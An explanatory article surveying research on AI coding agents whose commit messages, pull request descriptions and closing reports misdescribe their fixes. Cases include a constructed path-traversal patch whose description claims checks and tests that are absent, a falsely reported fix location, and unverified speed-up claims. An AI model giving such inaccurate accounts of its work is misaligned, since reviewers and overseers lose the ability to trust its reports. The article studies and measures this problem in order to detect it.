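# When AI-written explanations of bug and security fixes misdescribe the change

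## When does an explanation misdescribe a fix?

Language models now repair many software bugs and security holes, and they also write explanations of what was wrong and what the new code does about it. An explanation misdescribes the fix when it claims something that the code change does not contain, such as a safety check that was never added, or when it leaves out something important that the change does.

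When a programmer edits part of a program, a tool compares the old text with the new and lists the lines that differ in a *diff*. A plus sign marks each added line, a minus sign marks each removed line, and unmarked lines show the surrounding text. A *commit* stores one set of edits in the project's history with a short *commit message*. A *pull request* (PR) is a proposal, with a title and a description, to add one or more commits to a project. Another person normally reviews it before *merging* it, which makes it part of the project.

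An *explanation* here is any prose a model attaches to its fix: commit messages, pull request (PR) descriptions, statements of the bug's cause, and the *closing report*, the summary an agent gives its user when it says the work is finished. Reviewers and later developers depend on these explanations. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a commit message describes the change from one version of the code to the next, whereas a code comment describes a single version. The Linux kernel project requires contributors to state both what a patch changes and why. Reviewers rely on the description even more when the author is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls pull requests from such agents largely black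 boxes.

The *root cause* of a bug is the fault in the code that produces the failure people notice. If a web page crashes whenever a customer has no address, for example, the crash is the symptom, and the root cause is a function that assumes every customer has one. A *patch* is a diff meant to repair such a fault. Projects usually check patches with tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. A *plausible patch* passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. In *EviACT* (2026), a study of a repair agent, two annotators read 100 patches that had passed and judged 78 correct. Another 12 suited the tests without repairing the bug in general, for instance by hard-coding the behaviour the tests exercise, and the evidence on the remaining ten was inconclusive.

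### A constructed example

The following case is constructed; no model or project produced it. A website keeps its users' uploaded files in one directory, and a Python function turns a file name into a full path:

```python
def upload_path(name):
    return os.path.join("/srv/uploads", name)
```

The visitor chooses `name`. For `report.pdf`, the function correctly returns `/srv/uploads/report.pdf`. But `..` means "the directory above", so the name `../../etc/passwd` produces `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd`, which the operating system resolves to `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Linux machine. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this flaw as *CWE-22*, path traversal. The entry distinguishes relative traversal, which uses `..` to move up directories, from absolute traversal, in which the attacker supplies a full path.

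An agent receives the bug report and submits this diff:

```diff
 def upload_path(name):
+    if ".." in name: return None
     return os.path.join("/srv/uploads", name)
```

It attaches this description:

> This change fixes path traversal in `upload_path` and adds regression tests for traversal attempts. The function now resolves the requested path and checks it against the upload directory. Valid file names behave as before.

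*"The function now resolves the requested path and checks it against the upload directory."* To resolve a path is to work out the location it really leads to, after following every `..` and every symbolic link (a file that points to another place). The diff contains no such step. The added line looks for two consecutive dots in the raw text of the name and does nothing else. Code that matched the sentence would look more like this:

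```python
base = os.path.realpath("/srv/uploads")
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
    return None
return path
```

Here `realpath` finds the file's true location, and `commonpath` finds the longest directory path it shares with the upload directory. If that shared path is not the whole upload directory, the file lies outside it. The code has to resolve the path before checking it. MITRE gives an example in which a program accepts any path that begins with `/safe_dir/` without resolving it, so `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes the check and the program deletes a file outside the safe directory. The resolution check is a *phantom change*, meaning a change that the explanation describes but the diff does not contain.

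*"Added regression tests for traversal attempts."* A regression test runs the repaired code on the input that used to break it, to catch the bug if it returns. The diff adds one line to one function and no tests, so the tests are also a phantom change.

The explanation "Fixes path traversal in `upload_path`" overstates the change. The new line stops `../../etc/passwd` but not `/etc/passwd`, which contains no dots. According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, `join` ignores every segment before an absolute path, so the call returns `/etc/passwd` without the upload directory. MITRE warns against relying on a list of forbidden characters for this sort of reason, and its real cases include a Python package with the same flaw in its use of `os.path.join`.

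The claim *"Valid file names behave as before"* is false for `notes..txt`, which is a valid name. Before the change, the function returned the file's path. Now it returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", with no error or log entry. The user who uploaded the file can no longer download it, and whoever investigates will find a description that wrongly rules out the cause. This is an *omitted change*, a significant effect of the diff that the explanation leaves out, and here the explanation also contradicts it.

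If the project's existing tests cover only ordinary names and a few `../` sequences, they will all pass, making the patch plausible. A reviewer who reads the description and sees the passing tests then has little reason to open the diff.

### The diff, the bug and the record

The sentences in that description are claims about different things, and checking them takes different evidence.

Anyone who has the diff can compare an explanation with it. Researchers call a mismatch between the two *message-code inconsistency* (MCI). Zhang and colleagues count a message as inconsistent if it omits, exaggerates or misrepresents parts of the change, or describes an intention that differs from what the code does. To build test material, they took real commit messages and had a model falsify each in one of seven ways. The model could replace the function name, file name or component with one that the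 change did not touch, reverse the operation ("add" for "remove"), or alter the stated purpose. It could also leave out a significant part of the change (an omitted change) or add a believable part that did not exist (a phantom change). Gong and colleagues sorted the mismatches they found in agents' pull requests into eight types, including phantom changes.

Comparing an explanation with the bug is harder, because the judge has to know what the bug was. For *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 1,756 explanations as correct or incorrect using the developers' patch, the bug report and the failing tests. In one bug, from a Java library for reading data files, a function returned its stored text without first checking that there was any. The repair system ReInFix identified the missing check, added it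 and fixed the bug. Another system, ThinkRepair, attributed the bug to returning the stored text, which is often the right thing to do. Its patch was wrong but passed every available test. An explanation like ThinkRepair's can match its own diff perfectly, because both reflect the same misunderstanding of the bug.

Other claims are about what the agent did, such as that it ran the tests, that they passed, or that the fix has reached the live website. The evidence for these claims is the log of the agent's commands and their output, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a real fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Reading the diff would not have exposed the false claim, because the diff was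 fine and only its reported location was wrong.

Comparing an explanation with both the diff and the bug gives the grid below. An explanation is *faithful to the diff* if its claims about the change are true of the diff and it omits no significant effect. It is *correct about the bug* if it names the actual root cause, whatever the diff does. Each cell gives a possible description of the same one-line change to `upload_path`.

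| | Correct about the bug | Wrong about the bug |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the diff** | "Nothing kept the path inside the upload directory. The function now refuses any name with two consecutive dots, `notes..txt` included. Absolute paths still get through." | "Downloads failed because some names contained typing errors. The function now returns `None` for every name with two consecutive dots." |
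| **Unfaithful to the diff** | "Nothing kept the path inside the upload directory. The function now resolves each path and checks it against that directory." | "Every account on the server could read the uploaded files. This change restricts each file to its owner." |

An explanation's cell does not depend on the quality of the patch. The top-left explanation accurately describes a poor fix, so a reviewer who reads it knows what is still missing. The bottom-left one is probably more dangerous, because a reader who knows about path traversal will recognise the right diagnosis and remedy and may check no further. Studies usually grade explanations against only the diff or only the bug, so the same set can score well on one and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

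### Hard cases

Some explanations do not fall neatly on either side of these definitions, and where a study puts them affects the rate it reports.

Suppose the agent had written only "Update file-name handling in `upload_path`". This message would be nearly useless to a reviewer but still faithful, because its words cover the refusal of `notes..txt`. The longer description is unfaithful on the same point because its details exclude that effect. If the diff had also switched off logging in another file, the short message would not have covered that, and the omission would count as a misdescription. Gong and colleagues draw the line differently. They count placeholder text as a type of inconsistency, and their automatic score depends partly on whether a description's length suits the amount of code changed. They concede that the score may penalise brief, accurate descriptions. Loose verbs also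 make it harder to judge whether a message is false. When Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 100 messages in which a model had falsified the operation, four were still true, because "update some code" and "add code" can describe the same edit.

A statement of intent can be true even when the implementation fails. For the one-line patch, it is accurate to write "The aim is to keep downloads inside the upload directory" but not "Downloads now stay inside the upload directory." Yang and colleagues describe a user who reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The calls were in the code, but the routine discarded every command it read because each block of commands began with a comment, and the same errors came back after a restart. The agent's statement was false because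 it claimed an effect that the code did not have. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition that includes intentions that differ from what the code does, so it would also catch some statements of aim. The milder rule has a practical justification, because a reviewer who reads about an aim still knows to check whether the code achieves it.

An omission can also be too small to matter, as when a description leaves out a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. But the number of changed lines is a bad guide to importance. In 2018 someone slipped a malicious component into event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, to steal the keys of Bitcoin wallets. According to Zhang and colleagues, the commit message described a routine update while the diff added a new dependency, meaning outside code that the library would rely on. The malicious code was in that dependency and went unnoticed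 for months. A better test is whether the omitted edit changes what the program does for some input, or what a careful reviewer would want to look at. People will still disagree about borderline cases.

The last kind of hard case is a claim that only running the code could settle, such as "the page now loads twice as fast" or "this works on Windows too". The diff neither contains nor contradicts such a claim. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of machine-written review comments, draws a related distinction between *intrinsic* errors, which contradict the input, and *extrinsic* errors, which the input merely fails to support. For work reports, Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if applicable evidence contradicts it or if it asserts something identifiable beyond what the records establish. A missing test alone does not make a claim unfaithful. They leave a claim unresolved when the evidence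 is unavailable, and 56 of the 395 disputed claims collected for one part of the study stayed unresolved.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, uses a narrower rule and counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. If the finished product later fails tests the agent never saw, that alone does not count against the agent's report of its own testing. If an agent tested its fix only on Linux but reported that it works on Windows, the report would probably be unfaithful under the first rule but not unsupported under the second. Two studies could therefore get different rates from the same reports without either making a mistake.

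### Precision, recall and specificity

Once people have decided which explanations are bad, they can measure how well a reviewer or program identifies them, often with three figures. *Precision* is the share of flagged explanations that are bad, *recall* is the share of bad explanations that the checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of good explanations that it leaves unflagged.

Take 100 descriptions, of which 20 misdescribe their diffs, and a checker that produces these counts:

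| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad descriptions | 15 | 5 |
| 80 good descriptions | 8 | 72 |

The checker flags 23 descriptions, and 15 of them are bad, so its precision is 15/23, or about 65%. It finds 15 of the 20 bad descriptions, a recall of 75%, and leaves 72 of the 80 good ones unflagged, a specificity of 90%. Each of these figures alone can make a poor checker look good. For example, a checker that flagged all 100 descriptions would have a recall of 100% but a specificity of zero.

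Precision also depends on how common bad descriptions are. If the same checker is run on 1,000 descriptions of which only 20 are bad, it still finds 15 of the bad ones, but it also wrongly flags 98 (10%) of the 980 good ones. Only 15 of its 113 flags are right, so precision falls from 65% to 13%, while recall and specificity stay the same.

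## How often do agents' pull requests claim changes that are not in the diff?

Clear mismatches between an agent's description and its diff seem to be rare. In the largest direct count, of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents, a scoring formula flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as a poor match for the code. But the formula uses only the size of the change, the kinds of file edited and the wording of the description, so a description that claims a safety check the agent never wrote can still get a perfect score.

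Gong and colleagues took these PRs from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects. They started with the 33,596 PRs from projects that more than 100 GitHub users had bookmarked with a star. From these, they kept the ones that were closed (merged or rejected), came from projects with one of two permissive licences, and belonged to one of the six most common kinds of task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

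### How the score works

Each description gets a similarity score *s* between 0 and 1:

> *s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope component measures whether the length of the description suits the number of lines changed. The file-type component measures whether the PR edits the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. This component has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. The task-type component measures whether the wording fits the PR's label, for instance "bug fix". The formula flags any PR that scores below 0.61.

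Suppose an agent repairs a crash in a program that reads image files. It edits only `parser.c` and writes, "Fixes the crash and adds tests for malformed headers." The description's length suits the change and its wording suits a bug fix, so scope and task type each score 1. The diff touches no test file, so file type scores 0. The weighted total is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the formula flags the PR.

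Suppose the agent writes, "Fixes the crash by adding a bounds check on the header length in `parser.c`." A *bounds check* makes sure that a position is inside a block of memory before the program reads or writes there. The diff only enlarges the block in `parser.c` from 64 bytes to 256, so a header longer than 256 bytes still crashes the program. The description has a suitable length, mentions the right kind of file and sounds like a bug fix, so it can score 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 and pass even though the diff adds no bounds check.

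The threshold is just above 0.6, so a description that fails completely on scope alone, or on task type alone, still passes with 0.7. File type can trigger a flag by itself, but only if its score is almost zero, because half marks there would give 0.8 overall. Most flagged PRs therefore either mention kinds of file they never touch or do badly on several components. The `upload_path` description would probably be flagged because it mentions tests that aren't in the diff. If that sentence were deleted, the description would probably pass, even though it would still contain the false claim about resolving the path.

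### What the 1.7% leaves out

To validate the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 PRs by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then chose the threshold with the best *F1*, which combines precision and recall. At that threshold, 0.61, the formula had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. Those figures imply that 42 of the 600 PRs were misaligned, and that the formula caught 23 of them, missed 19 and wrongly flagged 8 others.

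The researchers picked the threshold on the same 600 PRs, so the formula may do somewhat worse on other PRs. They concede that this weakens any claim about the absolute rate.

If the precision holds across the whole dataset, about 300 of the 406 flags are right, but the misses affect the total more. In the labelled sample, 19 of the 569 PRs that the formula did not flag were misaligned, or 3.3%. At that rate, about 760 of the 22,841 unflagged PRs in the dataset would be misaligned, bringing the total to roughly 1,060, or 4.6%. This is probably too high, because the researchers stratified their sample by agent, task and score, and flagged PRs make up 5.2% of it but only 1.7% of the dataset. Still, the true rate of clear misalignment could well be two or three times the published one. The researchers also counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned, so a mostly accurate description with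 one false sentence may not be included in the published rate.

The flagged share also varied widely between agents. The acceptance columns show the share of PRs that maintainers merged, and the last row is computed from the other rows.

| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Acceptance, flagged | Acceptance, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
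| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 20,572 | 172 (0.8%) | 62.2% | 82.5% |

The overall rate depends heavily on each agent's share of the PRs. Codex, which has a low rate, wrote 72% of them, while Copilot wrote 12% and accounted for 58% of the flags. Agents mostly work in different projects, with different rules and tasks, so the table is not a ranking of how honest they are. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of how agents' pull requests record their testing, does not rank the agents because only 62 of its 958 repositories contained PRs from more than one agent.

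Of 5,319 bug-fix pull requests, 113 (2.1%) were flagged, slightly above the average rate. Routine maintenance had the highest rate at 4.0%, followed by refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, at 3.5%. The rate was 1.5% for new features and 1.0% each for documentation and tests.

### Phantom changes and unfinished work

To study the types of mismatch, Gong and colleagues added 374 more flagged PRs to the 600 and found 432 that were misaligned or partially aligned. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 drafted eight categories, and two annotators revised them and sorted the PRs by hand. Phantom changes accounted for 196 of the 432 PRs (45.4%). In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

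Phantom changes accounted for 53.5% of the bug-fix descriptions judged faulty in that set, not of all bug-fix descriptions written by agents. The figure also depends on how the set was assembled, because 374 of the 974 PRs were included only because the formula had flagged them. The formula is best at detecting claims about a kind of file that the PR doesn't change, so it was unlikely to flag a description that claimed a nonexistent check inside an edited file.

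A phantom change can also arise when an agent announces a plan and never carries it out. Many of Copilot's mismatches seem to have arisen this way. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of them, whereas understated scope was the most common type for Cursor (52.8%), Devin (41.0%) and Codex (41.9%). Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts work, and until October 2025 the draft's first title was the user's own prompt, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). If a user asked for a file converter and then lost interest, the PR would have an empty diff and a title that described a converter, because the title was the user's original request.

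Descriptions could also become outdated. GitHub announced on 30 July 2025 that Copilot would start revising a pull request's title and description as it responded to reviewers' feedback (*Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date*, 2025). The agent PRs in this part of AIDev end in July 2025.

Gong and colleagues do not report how many PRs were empty or unfinished, but their advice suggests that they saw many. They tell users to verify that the agent committed its changes, and reviewers to check first that the diff is not empty and then to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "[Failed]".

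Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude that maintainers had closed without merging. They attributed 26 of the rejections to problems on the provider's side, such as a session that died or a usage limit, and counted PRs with no commits in that group. The median number of changed lines in the group was zero, so at least 13 of the 26 changed nothing. The 306 were a random sample of 1,497 rejected fixes, which gives a rough estimate of at least 60 empty PRs among the 1,497.

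Gong and colleagues flagged 113 bug fixes in total, from an overlapping set that left out some projects and added Codex. Empty PRs could plausibly account for a large part of these, though the comparison is loose and some empty PRs may have had modest descriptions that no one would flag. That makes the 1.7% less alarming, because a reviewer who opens an empty diff can see the problem at once. A bounds check that is claimed but missing from a non-empty diff is far harder to see, and the formula is worst at finding this kind of error.

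### Do flagged pull requests fare worse?

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged PRs and 80.0% of the others. For bug fixes, the rates were 17.7% and 73.6%. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in the agents. Reviewers may have noticed the false claims, but the merge rates alone don't show this.

Much of the gap comes from Copilot, though. Maintainers merged only 8 of its 234 flagged PRs, which would be expected if many were abandoned drafts. Without Copilot, they merged 107 of the remaining 172 flagged PRs (62.2%) and about 82.5% of the unflagged ones, so the gap falls from 52 percentage points to 20. Most of the remaining gap comes from Codex, where the difference is statistically significant. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code could easily be chance, since those three agents have only 44 flagged PRs in total. Gong and colleagues also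 fit a regression that controlled for the agent, the kind of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed, and flagged PRs still had lower acceptance.

Flagged PRs that maintainers merged took 55.8 hours on average, against 16.0 for unflagged ones. The study describes the difference as around 40 wasted hours per PR, but the figures measure time from opening to merging, and a PR can wait two days without anyone working on it. Only Codex showed a significant delay (38.6 hours against 5.7). Copilot's eight merged flagged PRs went through faster than its unflagged ones.

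Bad descriptions could be associated with rejection even if no reviewer noticed a mismatch. An agent that misunderstands a task may write both a poor description and poor code, and the maintainer may reject the PR for the code. A draft with a misleading title may be closed because it was abandoned. The amount of discussion also gives no sign that reviewers challenged false claims. Flagged PRs averaged fewer reviews than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64), although both differences were negligible by the study's measure. These low numbers do not rule out noticing, because a reviewer who notices a false claim can close the PR without commenting.

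The reasons given for rejecting PRs rarely show whether a description matched its diff. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected PRs, 109 from each of the same five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of them, no reviewer explained the decision. The share was 80.7% for Copilot, 82.6% for Codex and Cursor, and 62.4% for the human PRs. Their categories for the remaining rejections include wrong location, excessive size and new bugs, but no category covers descriptions that do not match the diff. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent PRs and found that the largest group had received no meaningful human attention before they were closed, often automatically after long inactivity.

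Some reviewers notice when a pull request doesn't do what it claims. Abujadallah and colleagues found 17 fixes that maintainers had rejected as incorrect or incomplete, including one that drew the comment "this PR is not doing what it says". But 151 of the 306 rejections they studied had no clear reason. Measuring how often reviewers catch false explanations would take experiments that control what the reviewers see.

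### Similar texts can still disagree

Two other studies from the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference seem at first to find no problem with agents' descriptions. Both use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* measures how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged agent PRs and 5,081 merged human PRs. With CodeBERT, a model trained on both code and prose, the mean similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. With a related model that also tracks how data moves through a program, it was 0.825 for agents and 0.782 for people. In both groups, the descriptions and diffs shared few words.

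The selection of PRs explains part of the difference from Gong and colleagues' results. Maintainers had merged 115 of the 406 PRs that the formula flagged, so a study of merged PRs would exclude nearly three quarters of them. Ogenrwot and Businge also removed agent PRs without patch text, which excluded the empty ones. These choices were sensible for a study of how agents modify code, but they removed the most obvious phantom changes before measurement.

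The larger problem is that an embedding mostly captures what a text is about. For the one-line patch to `upload_path`, "The function now refuses names with two consecutive dots" is true, and "The function now resolves the path and checks it against the upload directory" is false. Both sentences are about how the function handles file names for uploads, so both will probably have embeddings close to the diff's. The score also covers the whole description, so one false sentence in ten barely changes it, even if that sentence is the one about security.

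Half of the agents' CodeBERT scores lay between 0.914 and 0.961, which leaves little room to tell good descriptions from bad ones. Ogenrwot and Businge did not label any descriptions as true or false, so we can't know what a false one would have scored.

Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model on their 600 labelled PRs. It found 33 of the 42 misaligned descriptions but flagged about 400 PRs to do so, a precision of 0.083. Flagging PRs at random would have had a precision of 0.07, since 7% of the sample was misaligned. They used a different model from the other study, and a newer or larger one might do better, but the result fits the idea that similarity in topic is weak evidence of accuracy.

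The other study, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), sampled 647 agent PRs from the same AIDev subset and 571 human PRs. Its main scores, 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people, compare each PR's description with its commit messages, not with the code. An agent that claimed a bounds check that doesn't exist in both places would still look consistent.

To compare commit messages with the code, Pham and Ghaleb had a small model write a new message from each diff, then measured how similar the original message was to it. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. They also had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rate the quality of the commit messages. The median rating was 4 out of 10 for agents and 2 for people. They acknowledge that these measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

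These two studies are the closest available to a human baseline for how well descriptions match diffs, and on their measures agents do about as well as people. For the reasons above, that is weak evidence about false claims. Gong and colleagues scored no human PRs, so their work can't show whether 1.7% is high. People do write incomplete messages. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Imtiaz and colleagues that about 44% of commit messages omit either what changed or why. But a message that leaves out the reason can still describe the diff accurately.

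### Newer agents and claims about speed

According to Pham and Ghaleb, the agent PRs behind all of these figures date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have changed a lot since. Later studies of larger AIDev releases have focused on claims that a change makes the software faster, which people can test by running the code. A description can accurately report a new cache even if the cache doesn't speed anything up, so these studies do not count phantom changes.

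Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 fixes that six agents wrote for slow code. They included a fix only if they confirmed, by reading it, that it removed a real inefficiency. They then ran some of the code before and after the change. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the speedup the PR claimed, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected fixes that they could run, the PR's claim held for only 6.

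The samples are small and deliberately chosen. The rejected fixes all reported a measurement and the merged ones all changed a test, so neither group represents agents' fixes in general. The researchers also call the runs on rejected fixes a pilot, with three repetitions on workloads that agents mostly built. But the results suggest that a merge is poor evidence that a PR's claim is true. In one example, Devin reported cutting a scheduling function's runtime from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the PR and one merged it 1.1 hours after it opened, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

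Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, checked the reasons that PRs gave for their speed-ups. They extracted these reasons from 1,343 PRs in Python projects and decided in advance which low-level measurements had to change if each reason was true. For example, if a PR claims that the code now reads a file once instead of many times, the operating system should receive fewer requests to read it. A separate agent that never saw the PR's text or claim wrote a program to run the changed code, and the researchers then measured the old and new versions.

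Of the 82 PRs analysed, 32 ran faster, 28 showed no clear change and 22 ran slower. The expected sign of the claimed reason appeared in 34. In one PR, Claude Code claimed to pool network connections, meaning that the program would keep them open for reuse. The old and new versions opened the same number of connections, and the new one took 1.47 times as long. In another, Copilot claimed to load picture records on demand instead of all at once. The new version made 3.49 times as many requests to the operating system and read 2.47 times as much data, but it ran faster, so timing alone would have made the explanation seem correct.

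Sehgal and colleagues distinguish their check from that of Gong and colleagues, which looks for claimed changes that are missing from the code. Because the checks differ, the 34 out of 82 does not update the 1.7%, and comparing the two figures does not show that agents got worse. A test program may also show no sign of a change only because it never created the conditions where the change would matter, such as the repeated requests needed to test a cache. Up to 15 of the PRs came from one repository. Claude models supplied the labels and the test programs, and Claude Code was one of the agents studied. A planned human check of 300 PRs had not yet been done.

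Many performance PRs give readers little to check. In the set of 1,343, 57.3% backed their claim with reasoning alone or with nothing, and 16.5% cited a benchmark, a timed run on a fixed workload. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that 82.3% of agents' performance PRs and 80.6% of people's reported some form of validation, a difference that could be chance. Agents relied more on reasoning about the code (51.4% against 39.3%) and less on benchmarks (46.1% against 57.2%), but by the second quarter of 2026 they had caught up on benchmarks, with 60.1% against 58.7%. These are only rates of reporting a check. In the cal.com example from Qi and colleagues' study, where Devin sped up a scheduling function, the reported measurement went through review without anyone repeating it.

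## How often is the stated cause of the bug wrong?

An explanation can match its diff and still be wrong about the bug. Annotators judged 69.3% of 1,756 explanations from three repair systems to be incorrect. Those systems used older models, and some of the explanations were for patches that did not work. Tests of newer agents suggest that wrong diagnoses have become less common, but those tests do not measure the accuracy of the explanations that agents attach to their fixes.

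### The 1,756 explanations

Nguyen Tung and colleagues built the set to test MetaReJ, their program for detecting incorrect explanations. They re-ran three published repair systems on the bugs from the original evaluations, then removed incomplete and duplicate responses. ThinkRepair shows a model worked examples of repair reasoning and lets it try again when its fix fails tests. MORepair trains a model on code changes and the logic behind them. ReInFix is an agent that searches for things to use in the fix, such as variables and past changes. ThinkRepair and MORepair ran on CodeLlama 13B, a small coding model that Meta released in 2023, and ReInFix ran on GPT-4o.

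Three quarters of the explanations are about bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects that includes the developers' fixes and tests. The last row of the table is partly computed from the other rows.

| System | Model | Explanations | Incorrect | Rate on Defects4J | Rate on other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 377 (87.5%) | 88.1% | 87.1% |
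| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 614 | 434 (70.7%) | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 406 (57.1%) | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| All three | | 1,756 | 1,217 (69.3%) | 70.5% | 66.1% |

(The breakdown by dataset adds up to 1,219 incorrect explanations, two more than the main count, which makes no practical difference.)

Two annotators, each with three to five years of experience in programming and program repair, labelled every explanation separately. They could see the bug report, the developers' patch and the model's own patch. If they disagreed or one was unsure, a more experienced annotator joined the discussion. The two annotators' kappa was 0.78, which the researchers call substantial agreement, although it counts as moderate on the scale they cite. Each annotator spent about three minutes per explanation on average, which is short for a bug in an unfamiliar project, even with the developers'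 patch available.

One explanation the annotators marked correct was MORepair's for Cli-19, a bug in a library that reads command-line options. The library silently dropped some of the words a user typed, and the developers fixed this by moving the line that saves each word out of a conditional block. The explanation was marked correct because it described both the fault and the fix.

### Three wrong diagnoses

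In JacksonCore-8, the bug in a Java data-reading library that ThinkRepair and ReInFix diagnosed differently, the faulty line is in a function called `getTextBuffer`:

```java
if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;
```

The function returns text that the library has stored in one or more blocks of memory. If there is only one block, this line returns it. But `_currentSegment` can be `null`, Java's value for "nothing", and code that then tries to use the text will crash. ReInFix identified the missing check for `null` and added it.

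ThinkRepair's explanation wrongly attributed the bug to the part of the line that returns `_currentSegment`, which is correct whenever the block exists. Its patch passed the tests but was also wrong. A maintainer who trusted the explanation would have misunderstood how the function should behave.

Lang-40 concerns `containsIgnoreCase`, which should report whether one piece of text contains another regardless of capital letters. After handling missing input, the function does this:

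```java
return contains(str.toUpperCase(), searchStr.toUpperCase());
```

According to ThinkRepair's explanation, the line "will result in a stack overflow for certain inputs". A stack overflow is a crash caused by too many function calls being open at once, usually because a function keeps calling itself. This function doesn't call itself. The patch also keeps the line and adds a second call to `contains`, on a lower-case copy of the text, joined to the first by "or". If the original line overflowed the stack, the patched function would still crash.

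Nguyen Tung and colleagues don't state the real defect in Lang-40, but the code suggests one. Java capitalizes the German letter "ß" as "SS", so the function reports that "ß" contains "SS". The patch can't correct that because it adds an alternative with "or", which can't turn a "yes" into a "no".

A careful reader of the Lang-40 diff could have noticed that the supposedly dangerous line was still there. The Lang-12 diff contains no such clue, because the explanation matches the patch and both are wrong about the bug. The function builds a random string, optionally from a list of characters the caller supplies, and fails to check whether that list is missing or empty. ThinkRepair instead objected to a condition that tests whether two numbers, `start` and `end`, are both zero. It claimed that the condition should hold if either one is zero, and its patch changed "and" to "or".

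Asking a model to explain and fix code may encourage it to find fault with correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether short programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a correction. In repair tasks the code does contain a bug, but a model can still identify the wrong line as the cause, as ThinkRepair did in Lang-12.

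### What the 69.3% measures

The annotators judged whether each explanation was correct about the bug and its repair, not whether it matched the model's own diff. The Lang-12 explanation therefore counts as incorrect even though it describes its patch accurately, and the 69.3% can't be compared with the 1.7% of agents' PR descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged as a poor match for the code.

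Each explanation also received a single label. The annotators may have marked an explanation incorrect when it named the right cause but proposed a bad remedy, in which case the rate of wrong causes would be somewhat lower than 69.3%. *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (2026) uses a finer scheme that would show which part failed. Its evaluators separately assess an explanation's account of where the bug is, what caused it and what the patch changed, judging whether each is correct, complete and free of needless complication.

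The developers' patch is also an imperfect guide to the cause, because developers often tidy up nearby code while fixing a bug. For *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems (software that runs across several machines), three annotators marked only the code responsible for each bug. They left out tests, clean-up and extra safety checks unless these were needed to explain the cause.

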